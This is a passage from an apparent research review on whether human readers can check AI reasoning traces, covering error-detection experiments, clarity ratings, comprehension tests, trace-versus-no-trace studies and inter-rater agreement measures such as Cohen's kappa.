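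Localisation is better evidence here, because a rater can't tell from general suspicion which of four to seven steps to name. The graph's advantage over text was also larger on localisation, at 19 percentage points against 12, so the displays probably did help people find errors. The summary, colours and playback buttons were presented together, so the experiment cannot show which feature helped. Colour-coding may be particularly useful for finding errors where a number in the solution doesn't match the question.

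Zhou and colleagues say the imbalance let them cover all nine error types without tiring people, since a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions. They could instead have given each person five flawed and five sound solutions and rotated the error types between people.

The proportion of flawed items can also change how people judge. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of targets among the items people labelled. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one of its two experiments, the false-alarm rate passed 50% when 90% of items were targets, and the miss rate passed 50% when 10% were. Adding judges did not help in those two conditions, because a majority vote is usually wrong when most individuals are wrong. Participants who see nine flawed solutions in ten may likewise come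 to expect an error.

### Injected errors and natural ones

Injecting an error into a trace lets researchers control where it is, compare the flawed trace with an otherwise identical sound one, and give every type of error equal weight. But the hit rate depends largely on which errors they choose. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had falsified. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

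The type of error matters at least as much. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one explanation each of a model's moral judgement about an image and a short text. They asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error:

| Explanation | Flagged as containing an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | – |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
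| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

People were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other errors, based on d′ values calculated from the published rates. Some may have noticed a gap and thought the missing step too obvious to mention. But omissions were the most common fault in all six models whose unaltered output Park and colleagues examined. If the three error types were equally common, raters would catch 58% of errors. If omissions made up 62% of errors, roughly their share in the models' own output, equally sensitive raters would catch 50%. Lim and colleagues injected only wrong calculations and wrong premises, and only one of the nine error types in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was a missing step.

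Natural errors have the right mix by definition, but someone has to find them first. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of faulty programs at OpenAI. For one set, contractors hid bugs in a model's code, usually after checking that an AI critic sometimes missed them. The other set contained the model's own errors, which a reviewer had already caught. These natural bugs were easier to find and less severe. However, the set excluded bugs that reviewers had overlooked, so the result does not show that natural errors are generally easy to find.

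There is some evidence that such a set leaves out many errors because reviewers miss them. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic model over answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Where the critic objected, people who saw the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a substantial problem. In a separate check without criticisms, a second reviewer lowered the rating enough to indicate a substantial problem for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages come from differently selected answers, so the gap doesn't measure the critic's benefit exactly. Even so, the first reviewers had clearly passed many faulty answers, and the errors they missed matter most for oversight.

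### One error among hundreds of steps

A rater can see every step of a four-step trace at once and check each against the question. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) used 13 much longer traces from DeltaBench, a collection with hand-marked errors. The traces had 2,030 sentences in total, about 156 each. In a preliminary survey, four of nine experienced users reported that they could not trace premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or doubled back.

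Natural errors in long traces may also have no single location. Chen and colleagues describe a DeepSeek-R1 trace about a New York Yankees player's batting record in 1977. Early steps gave some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", and later steps restated them as facts without new evidence. A rater could reasonably name either the step that gave the doubtful figure or the step that first restated it as fact.

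Other errors do no harm because the model corrects them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that reasoning models check a recent step about 19 times per trace, and that the corrections are more likely to be right than the statements they replace. In the jacket trace, for example, the model adds the two discounts and then corrects the mistake. A protocol for long traces must specify whether raters should report the first error, the first uncorrected error or the error that produced the wrong answer. In a short trace with a single injected error, these are normally the same.

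Injecting an error is also harder in a long trace. A researcher who changes a value at step 40 must update every later step that depends on it, or the trace will contain contradictions that reveal the error. Letting the model continue from the altered step would avoid this rewriting, but the model may correct the error.

False alarms could also accumulate. A 7.7% false-alarm rate over 3.8 steps means about a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to any one step. If that chance stayed the same and each step were independent, a reader of a sound 156-step trace would raise at least one false alarm 96% of the time. Real readers would probably become more tolerant as they went on and so miss more errors. We can't tell from the short-trace studies how much either rate would change. Chen and colleagues asked 16 people to locate errors in long traces using a visual tool. The participants rated the tool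 6.25 out of 7 for locating erroneous steps, but the study doesn't report how many errors they found.

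## Ratings of clarity and tests of comprehension

To learn whether readers can follow a trace, researchers can ask them to rate its clarity or test them on its content. Neither method requires planting an error in the trace. Ratings take less work because nobody has to write questions and settle the right answers, and they also record things that a test misses, such as how tiring the trace was to read.

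### Rating four kinds of trace

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports ratings from 100 people recruited on Prolific. The Arizona State University team divided them into four groups of 25, and each group saw only one kind of trace. All four groups saw the same five questions about overlapping jobs and offices. One question, for example, listed positions held by the French politician Gilbert Collard and asked which he held while he was a member of the European Parliament.

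One group read raw traces from DeepSeek R1. A second read summaries of those traces, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 100 words, and a third read explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact. The fourth read what the team calls correct traces, which a program assembles from a template. Each correct trace states how the two periods relate in time and then quotes the relevant fact. In the Collard example, the R1 trace is about 320 words long and the correct trace is 40.

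After each example, participants rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5. At the end, they answered three questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, also on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Item | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
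| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Found the reasoning consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

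The paper's headline figures for R1 traces are 3.39 for interpretability, the average of the first six scores in that column, and 4.59 for workload, the average of the last three. The captions in both this version and an earlier one, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), label the individual scores as medians. They are almost certainly means, because the median of whole-number ratings is always a whole number or ends in .5.

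R1 traces scored lowest on every statement, but 3.39 is above the midpoint of the scale, so readers leaned slightly towards agreeing that they could follow the traces. The workload scores are much more negative. The R1 traces were both longer and messier than the others, so it is hard to tell whether readers disliked the length or the messiness. A fairer test of messiness would compare raw traces with tidy ones of the same length.

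The team also fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of trace. Training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and training on the correct traces generally gave the lowest. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design the traces they train on separately from the text they show to users.

The 2025 version reports no significant difference in mental demand between R1 traces and summaries (p = 0.055) or explanations (p = 0.21), although the average scores differ by more than 1.7 points. No set of answers from groups of about 25 could produce both those averages and the reported test statistics, so at least one of the two is wrong. This doesn't affect the results for the six statements, where the gaps are large.

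### Six questions, one impression

The six statements are meant to cover four properties: predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness. But the explanations scored between 4.26 and 4.29 on all six, so readers may have based every rating on the same general impression of the text. The two statements under "faithfulness" cover only gaps and consistency with the facts supplied, not the model's computation.

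Other researchers have since reused the scale. *R2IF* (2026), a paper on training models to call software functions, had eight evaluators rate five tasks on the same four properties. The paper's own method scored between 4.78 and 4.85 on each property, and the three alternatives scored between 2.28 and 3.30. The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7 as evidence of reliability. This statistic is high when people who give one item a high score also give the others high scores. That would happen if all the items measured understanding, but also if they all measured how polished the text looked. The evaluators took no comprehension test that could distinguish between these two explanations.

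Workload scores are also hard to compare between studies. In an experiment described below, people who read raw DeepSeek-R1 traces reported a median workload of 20.5 out of 100, whereas the other study's score of 4.59 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 90% of the way to the top. The two teams used different questionnaire items, problems and kinds of participants. A workload score is therefore informative mainly when compared with another condition of the same experiment.

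### Asking which step caused another

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked readers questions that had correct answers. Participants saw a school arithmetic problem and the opening of a model's trace, split into sentences, with one sentence marked as the target. They chose which of four earlier sentences had caused the model to write the target as it did.

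To find the true answer, the researchers deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. They switched off random sampling, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model then scored how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded scores in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found them all accurate. Each question offered one sentence whose removal changed the target and three whose removal did not. As a hint, participants saw how the target would have begun without the crucial sentence.

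Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions drawn from 30 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They got 29.0% right on average (95% interval roughly 27% to 31%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Taking longer over a question did not help, nor did a scientific background or experience with AI. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was right 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, which is below chance, on Qwen3-32B's.

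One of the test's examples shows why people did so badly. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have begun a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find…" The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious but wrong choice. Deleting it made no difference because the model could still read the 60 in the problem itself.

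A reader who picks the restatement has understood the trace, because that sentence contains the information that the target repeats and would be the natural source in a person's written working. But the test measures causal role, which depends on how a particular model continues a text, and a trace can be entirely legible even when readers cannot see its causal structure. *State over Tokens* (2025) also distinguishes reading a trace as logical steps from explaining the computation.

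The deletion method can also wrongly score two sentences as having no influence when they carry the same information, because removing either one alone may change nothing. Reasoning traces are very repetitive, so this error could be common. We also don't know how well people would do on the same test with a human writer's reasoning. They might find it just as hard to guess which remark, if left out, would have changed the writer's next sentence.

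The low score is therefore poor evidence that people can't follow traces, but it is good evidence against overseers using a trace to infer which steps caused which. Participants were wrong about seven times in ten when they made this kind of judgement, such as deciding that the model reached step 12 because of step 5.

Questions that test legibility should be about connections made in the text itself. Lim and colleagues call a grasp of these connections structural understanding. A reader who has it can say what each part of the reasoning does and how the parts depend on one another. For the jacket trace, a suitable question would be why the model multiplies 0.8 by 0.9. The answer, that the second discount applies to the reduced price, is in the trace and is correct whatever the model was computing internally.

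### ReTrace's displays against raw text

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, asked questions of this kind and collected ratings of ease and workload. Their system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the lines of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and verifying it. Gemini also writes a short summary of each phase. One display shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them as a timeline in which longer phases take up more room. Readers can click through to the original text in both displays.

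Eighteen people, recruited through a university mailing list, each read three traces: an arithmetic problem, a logic puzzle and a question about a passage on a medieval war. They saw one trace as raw text, one in blocks and one as a timeline, with no time limit. They had to summarise the model's strategy, name the ways it verified its work, estimate how much of the trace was verification, and find the step at which the model became confident. Two researchers graded the summaries from 0 to 2 without knowing which display the participant had used.

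| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy summary, median score out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Participants who identified verification methods | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Median error in estimating the share spent on verification | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Participants who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Participants who judged the final answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
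| Ease, median out of 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload, median out of 100 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Felder and colleagues conclude that both displays improved comprehension and reduced effort. The evidence on effort is fairly good, since the timeline was significantly easier than raw text, the blocks significantly reduced workload, and 17 of 18 participants preferred one of the displays. Neither display made people significantly faster.

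The evidence on comprehension is weaker. Felder and colleagues report a significant gain only in estimating the share of steps spent on verification, and the displays showed that figure. The share for the arithmetic trace was 65.3%, so a participant who read it off the screen and rounded it to 65 would be off by 0.3 points. Readers of the raw text had to guess how another model had labelled the lines. The better strategy summaries are open to a similar objection, because the displays included a one-sentence summary of every phase. Some participants may have understood Gemini's summary without understanding the trace, and they would have had no reason to notice if the summary were wrong.

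The answer key for the question about confidence is also debatable. Four participants who used the displays chose a much earlier step than the one in the key, and one of them explained that the model had already solved the problem by then. This is a sensible reading of a trace in which the model finds the answer early and then keeps checking it. Long traces often follow this pattern, so anyone writing comprehension questions about them should first check whether careful readers agree on the answers.

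The timeline was rated easiest but had the lowest scores on three of the tests in the table. With 18 people, these differences could easily be chance, but they don't support the idea that people best understand the display they find easiest.

### When ratings and test scores agree

Several experiments have both collected ratings from readers and tested their performance, and the ratings usually changed more than the performance did. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) rewrote solutions as self-contained steps with clickable links between them. The analysis included 37 people who checked solutions in this format and 43 who checked ordinary step-by-step text. Each person judged four arithmetic solutions, two of them wrong. Readers of the structured format gave it higher ratings for ease of use (6.09 out of 7, against 5.69 for ordinary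 text) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43), but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for readers of ordinary text.

None of the differences in performance, including accuracy, is significant. Even so, 24 of the 43 people who read ordinary text recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 13 of the 37 who read the structured version. The evidence for a difference in ratings is also weak, because Schröppel used a one-sided test and the result for usefulness would probably not have been significant in a two-sided one. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer layout.

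Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, compared three ways of presenting reasoning and found a difference in readers' effort but not in their comprehension. Eighteen graduate students read the reasoning of four models on questions about law, medicine and short stories, presented as a debate transcript, as 12 attempts with a vote count, or as a graph of the steps that most attempts shared. The students answered two multiple-choice questions about which point most attempts relied on and where the dissenting attempts diverged from the majority. The people who wrote the answer key never saw the graph, so they could not favour it.

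Participants answered 82% of questions correctly with the graph, 82% with the separate attempts and 79% with the debate. Yet they rated the graph almost a point less effortful than the separate attempts on a five-point scale, and 14 of the 18 preferred it for future use. Each percentage is based on only 72 answers, so the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

Time probably explains part of this pattern. The median reader spent 3.4 minutes on a question with the graph and 5.1 with the separate attempts. People with no time limit can make up for a difficult text by working harder, so the difficulty appears in their effort ratings but not in their answers. A strict limit would force them to stop early, so I would expect effort ratings and test scores to agree more closely.

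A general rating can be a poor guide to performance, as with Lim and colleagues' preference vote. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), an older study of simpler models, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. It found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped.

Levy and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected to do, and their predictions were almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of −0.09). This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it looks, because nearly everyone scored close to chance, so much of the variation between participants was unpredictable luck.

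### Clear text, mistaken reader

Clarity ratings and comprehension tests should agree best when readers notice their difficulty. Readers who meet garbled notation or lose track of a calculation know that something is wrong and can say so. When a step is missing or an assumption is unstated, they often fill the gap without noticing and then rate the reasoning as clear. Park and colleagues' finding that people flagged omissions much less often than contradictions fits this account.

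For the Collard question, for example, the correct trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes the fact that he was general secretary from 2018 to 2022. Both sentences are easy to understand. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model had considered his other positions and ruled them out, but the trace doesn't mention any. The R1 trace does, stating that his party membership covered the same period and that the choice between the two was a matter of interpretation. Across the five questions, readers gave the correct traces 4.72 for having no major gaps and the R1 traces 3.33. The longer R1 trace may have seemed to have more gaps because it included doubts about the answer.

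The 2026 paper also includes a deliberately wrong trace for the Collard question, which uses the same template as the correct one and reads just as smoothly. It names the wrong time relation and quotes Collard's Socialist Party membership, which ended in 1992. Bhambri and colleagues report no ratings for the wrong traces, though these would have shown whether a trace can score highly when its sentences make sense but its reasoning doesn't.

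Research on teaching suggests that a smooth explanation can be enough to make people feel they understand. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) describes earlier work in which learners who were given common misconceptions as correct explanations felt that they understood the subject well. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a study by Rozenblit and Keil in which people believed they knew how a zip or a bicycle works, but their confidence fell sharply when they were asked to explain it.

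The bicycle result suggests that rating studies could easily be improved by asking readers a question about each trace before they rate it. Bhambri and colleagues' participants rated each trace straight after reading it, without having to use it first. A question about its content would have given those who had misread it a chance to find out before rating it. Researchers could then report how many readers called a trace clear but answered the question wrong, which average ratings and average test scores don't show.

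## Experiments comparing readers with and without a trace

Raters can sometimes judge an answer without using the trace, as with the jacket and pink frog problems. To measure how much traces help, researchers therefore need a control group that judges the same answers without seeing the traces.

Most of the experiments described so far lacked a comparison group that saw no trace. Kirchner and colleagues compared solutions from different models, and Zhou and colleagues compared displays, but all their raters saw some reasoning. Lim and colleagues included a direct-answer format, but they displayed it as steps, and everyone who saw it also saw the same problem worked out in five other formats.

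### Five groups judging hard exam answers

The most direct test is the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. One of its five groups of 25 saw only DeepSeek R1's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries of R1's traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Accepted answers that were wrong (false trust) |
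|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 75.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 40.9% |

Someone who accepted every answer would have a false trust of 50%, so the readers who saw only the answer did little better. Palod and colleagues state that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their figures show the reverse. They acknowledge in a footnote that false trust was highest with the answer alone, and suggest that those readers knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

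They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One way to test this claim is to calculate sensitivity, or d′. The next table counts accepting a correct answer as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. Earlier, a hit meant flagging an error, but d′ is the same either way.

| Shown with the answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
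|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Some hit rates differ slightly from the recall figures, apparently because the paper's tables include slightly different numbers of participants.

The results do not support the claim about the two-sided explanation. Readers of the raw trace distinguished correct from wrong answers just as well, and readers of the summary also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the control group did. The two-sided explanation mainly made people more cautious. Those who read it accepted 57% of all answers, compared with 65% for readers of the trace, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

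It is also doubtful that any of the explanations helped. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +17 points if each judgement is treated as independent, so the study doesn't establish that the trace helped. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 110 people per group. There was also no sign that the trace made people accept more wrong answers.

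### What readers did with the explanations

One exam problem was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. V3's case against this answer lists mistakes that someone might have made, such as a wrong sign when integrating by parts, which would give π²/4 + 2, but it identifies no actual mistake. Because V3 wrote objections to every answer, readers couldn't infer from the presence of objections that an answer was wrong. They had to judge whether the objections applied, which is hard for someone who can't do the calculus. This may be why the two-sided explanation made readers more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the trace did.

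Before showing people the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues also asked them whether they could solve the problem. When people said they could not, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with the trace and 80.0% without it. A trace could plausibly help people who have no method of their own and distract those who do. But these subgroups are small, and participants sorted themselves into them.

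After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of raw traces and 83.0% of the arguments in favour, even though V3 wrote those arguments without seeing R1's trace. According to the published percentages, readers had accepted 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones when they called a trace helpful, compared with 53% and 22% when they called it unhelpful.

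The question about helpfulness came after the verdict, so there are two possible explanations. A trace that seems helpful may make people less critical, or people may have called the trace helpful because they had just accepted the answer. Asking half of the participants about helpfulness before they gave a verdict would help to separate the two.

### Solving problems with an AI's reasoning on screen

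In a much larger experiment, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 Americans answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. For each question, they had to consult a chatbot at least once and could ask it as many follow-ups as they liked. The chatbot was right on five of the ten, so anyone who copied all its answers would score 5.

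| Chatbot's reply | Mean score | Mean estimate of own score | Overestimation | Mean session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 43 min |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 51 min |
| Summary with answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 59 min |

The full-trace group scored significantly lower than both other groups, but the trace was not the only difference between them. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, while the other two groups used GPT-5, whose full traces are hidden. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the final answer.

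Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but this matches only the models' first replies, not the conversations that followed. A participant who doubted an answer and asked for another look might have got better help from GPT-5. The team argues that the button gave people a chance to think for themselves, so any effect it had should have helped the full-trace group. But it could also have left some people with a long trace and no clear verdict. We can't tell how much of the lower score was due to the trace, the model or the button.

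Comparing the summary with the answer alone better isolates the summary's effect, because both groups used GPT-5. Their scores differed by 0.07 of a question, and the 95% interval for the summary's effect ran from about −0.37 to +0.23. If summaries helped at all, they probably added no more than a quarter of a question out of ten. People who saw them still trusted the chatbot more (3.83 out of 5, against 3.61) and found it more interesting to use.

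Participants' accounts suggest why the reasoning didn't help more. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group described using the chatbot as their main source of answers. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, described working out an answer before comparing it with the model's. A tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one participant reported asking the chatbot to "dumb it down".

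### Readers' estimates of their own scores

All three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly. The group that saw the full trace overestimated its score the most, but its average estimate was almost the same as the answer-only group's. Nearly all of the difference in overestimation between these two groups came from the full-trace group's lower score, which its members didn't notice.

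Within each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10. Their confidence on individual questions was only slightly more informative. If you picked one of a participant's right answers and one of their wrong ones at random, the right answer would have the higher confidence rating about 59% of the time in the answer-only and summary groups and 56% in the full-trace group, compared with 50% by chance.

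The team promised participants 40 pence for estimating their own score exactly, which gave them a reason to be careful. Those who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluating of their own thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). So a reviewer saying they checked a trace carefully is weak evidence that their verdict is right. Everyone had the chatbot's help, so the experiment can't show whether people would have overestimated as much working alone.

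### Reasoning that makes people agree

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, avoided the problem of comparing different models by using only Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had 752 people predict whether job candidates would be hired, first alone and then again after seeing the model's recommendation. One group saw no reasoning with the recommendation, a second saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation.

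In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others, and they knew the AI lacked it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
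| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Showing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even when they knew it was missing the most important fact. The increase was significant in every case except brief reasoning in the first half (p = 0.053). Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that visible reasoning leads people to neglect their own knowledge. This may be partly right, but they also note that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half. A group that starts out more accurate has less room to improve, so neglect of the extra rating may not explain all of its smaller improvement.

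The wording of the reasoning matters too. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people decided whether to accept an AI's answers to factual questions. They accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A single sentence about the AI's confidence had a larger effect, with people accepting 96% of answers when the AI expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt.

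Readers who accepted an answer despite flawed reasoning were not necessarily mistaken, because the answer could still be correct. In the published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning places Miami in California. Sun, Wei and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none, but their experiment can't support this because every condition offered some reasoning.

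### Radiologists did better with explanations

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from a study of experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning averaging 189 words. The step-by-step group's accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI, and 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) higher than that of the group given little or no explanation.

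Some of the second difference may come from better diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the plain format. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of correcting for this. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which the formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored about 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. They note that the second method drops the cases in which the AI's help made more of a difference.

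When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. These figures don't support the paper's suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the AI's errors. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making correct diagnoses more convincing.

### When more acceptance helps

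Palod and colleagues' raw traces had a similar effect. Readers who saw them accepted more of the right answers than readers who saw no trace, but both groups accepted 54% of the wrong ones. By the usual measure of sensitivity, checkability improved, because the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widened. But the traces would not have helped an overseer who needs people to catch errors.

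Whether greater acceptance is useful depends on how often the AI is right. The following table applies the acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues' experiment to AIs of different accuracy, assuming that readers would behave in the same way:

| AI answers that are right | Verdicts correct, answer alone | Verdicts correct, raw trace | Verdicts correct, arguments for and against | Accepting everything |
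|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.7% | 51.8% | 56.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 60.5% | 60.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 57.5% | 69.2% | 64.8% | 80% |

The trace and the two-sided explanation work equally well when half the answers are wrong. The trace works better when the AI is usually right, and the two-sided explanation works better when the AI is usually wrong. But if the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting every answer unread does better than all three groups.

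The experiments may disagree partly because their AIs differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right on most of the radiology cases, so explanations that made its diagnoses more convincing would have helped on average. Fernandes and colleagues' chatbot was wrong half the time, and Chen, Gao and Liang's AI lacked a crucial fact, so agreeing with these AIs more often helped less or did harm.

Expertise is another likely reason. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of experience and could check each step against their own knowledge and the scan. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not check the steps this way. The radiologists also read short explanations that GPT-4 wrote when asked to explain its diagnosis, so their results may not carry over to raw traces. To test whether expertise matters, researchers could give experts and novices the same traces and answers, with a no-trace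 control for each group, and report verdicts on right and wrong answers separately.

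## Agreement among raters

When there is no answer key, researchers can ask several people to judge the same traces and measure how closely their judgements match. If the judgements match poorly, a trace's score depends partly on who read it.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. But raters also match by luck, and they do so often when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

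κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose one rater calls 30% of traces flawed and another calls 20% flawed. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say "flawed" for 6% of traces (0.3 × 0.2) and both say "sound" for 56% (0.7 × 0.8), so Pₑ is 62%. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

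Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, had two people examine 42 records of failed attempts by AI systems, some of which could use tools. For each record, the raters said whether it contained each of 17 kinds of error, such as a false reasoning step or a repetitive cycle. They agreed on 86.8% of the 714 decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that these figures imply:

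Pₑ = (0.868 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) = 0.75

Two people labelling at random, at the same rates as these raters, would have agreed about 75% of the time. The paper also reports how well a model's labels matched each rater's, which is enough to work out the approximate counts:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 57 | 34 | 91 |
| First rater: no | 60 | 563 | 623 |
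| Total | 117 | 597 | 714 |

Nearly all the chance agreement comes from "no" labels. One rater answered "no" to 87.3% of the questions and the other to 83.6%, so both would answer "no" 73% of the time by chance. At least one rater reported an error in 151 decisions, and both did in only 57 of these (38%).

Even the kappa of 0.472 may overstate agreement, because it pools all 17 kinds of error. In a larger sample, a model found false reasoning steps in 83% of failed attempts, while many other kinds of error were rare. Two raters who always ticked the three most common kinds and never the rest would get a pooled kappa of 1 without reading anything. Calculating a separate kappa for each kind of error would avoid this problem.

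Kappa can also be higher when percentage agreement is lower. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged whether each of 25 outputs from the model Minerva-7B contained a correction. They agreed on 84%, slightly less than the *AlphaDiana* raters, but their kappa was higher, at 0.68. One found corrections in 13 outputs and the other in 11, so the two labels were about equally common and chance agreement was 50%.

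### More raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

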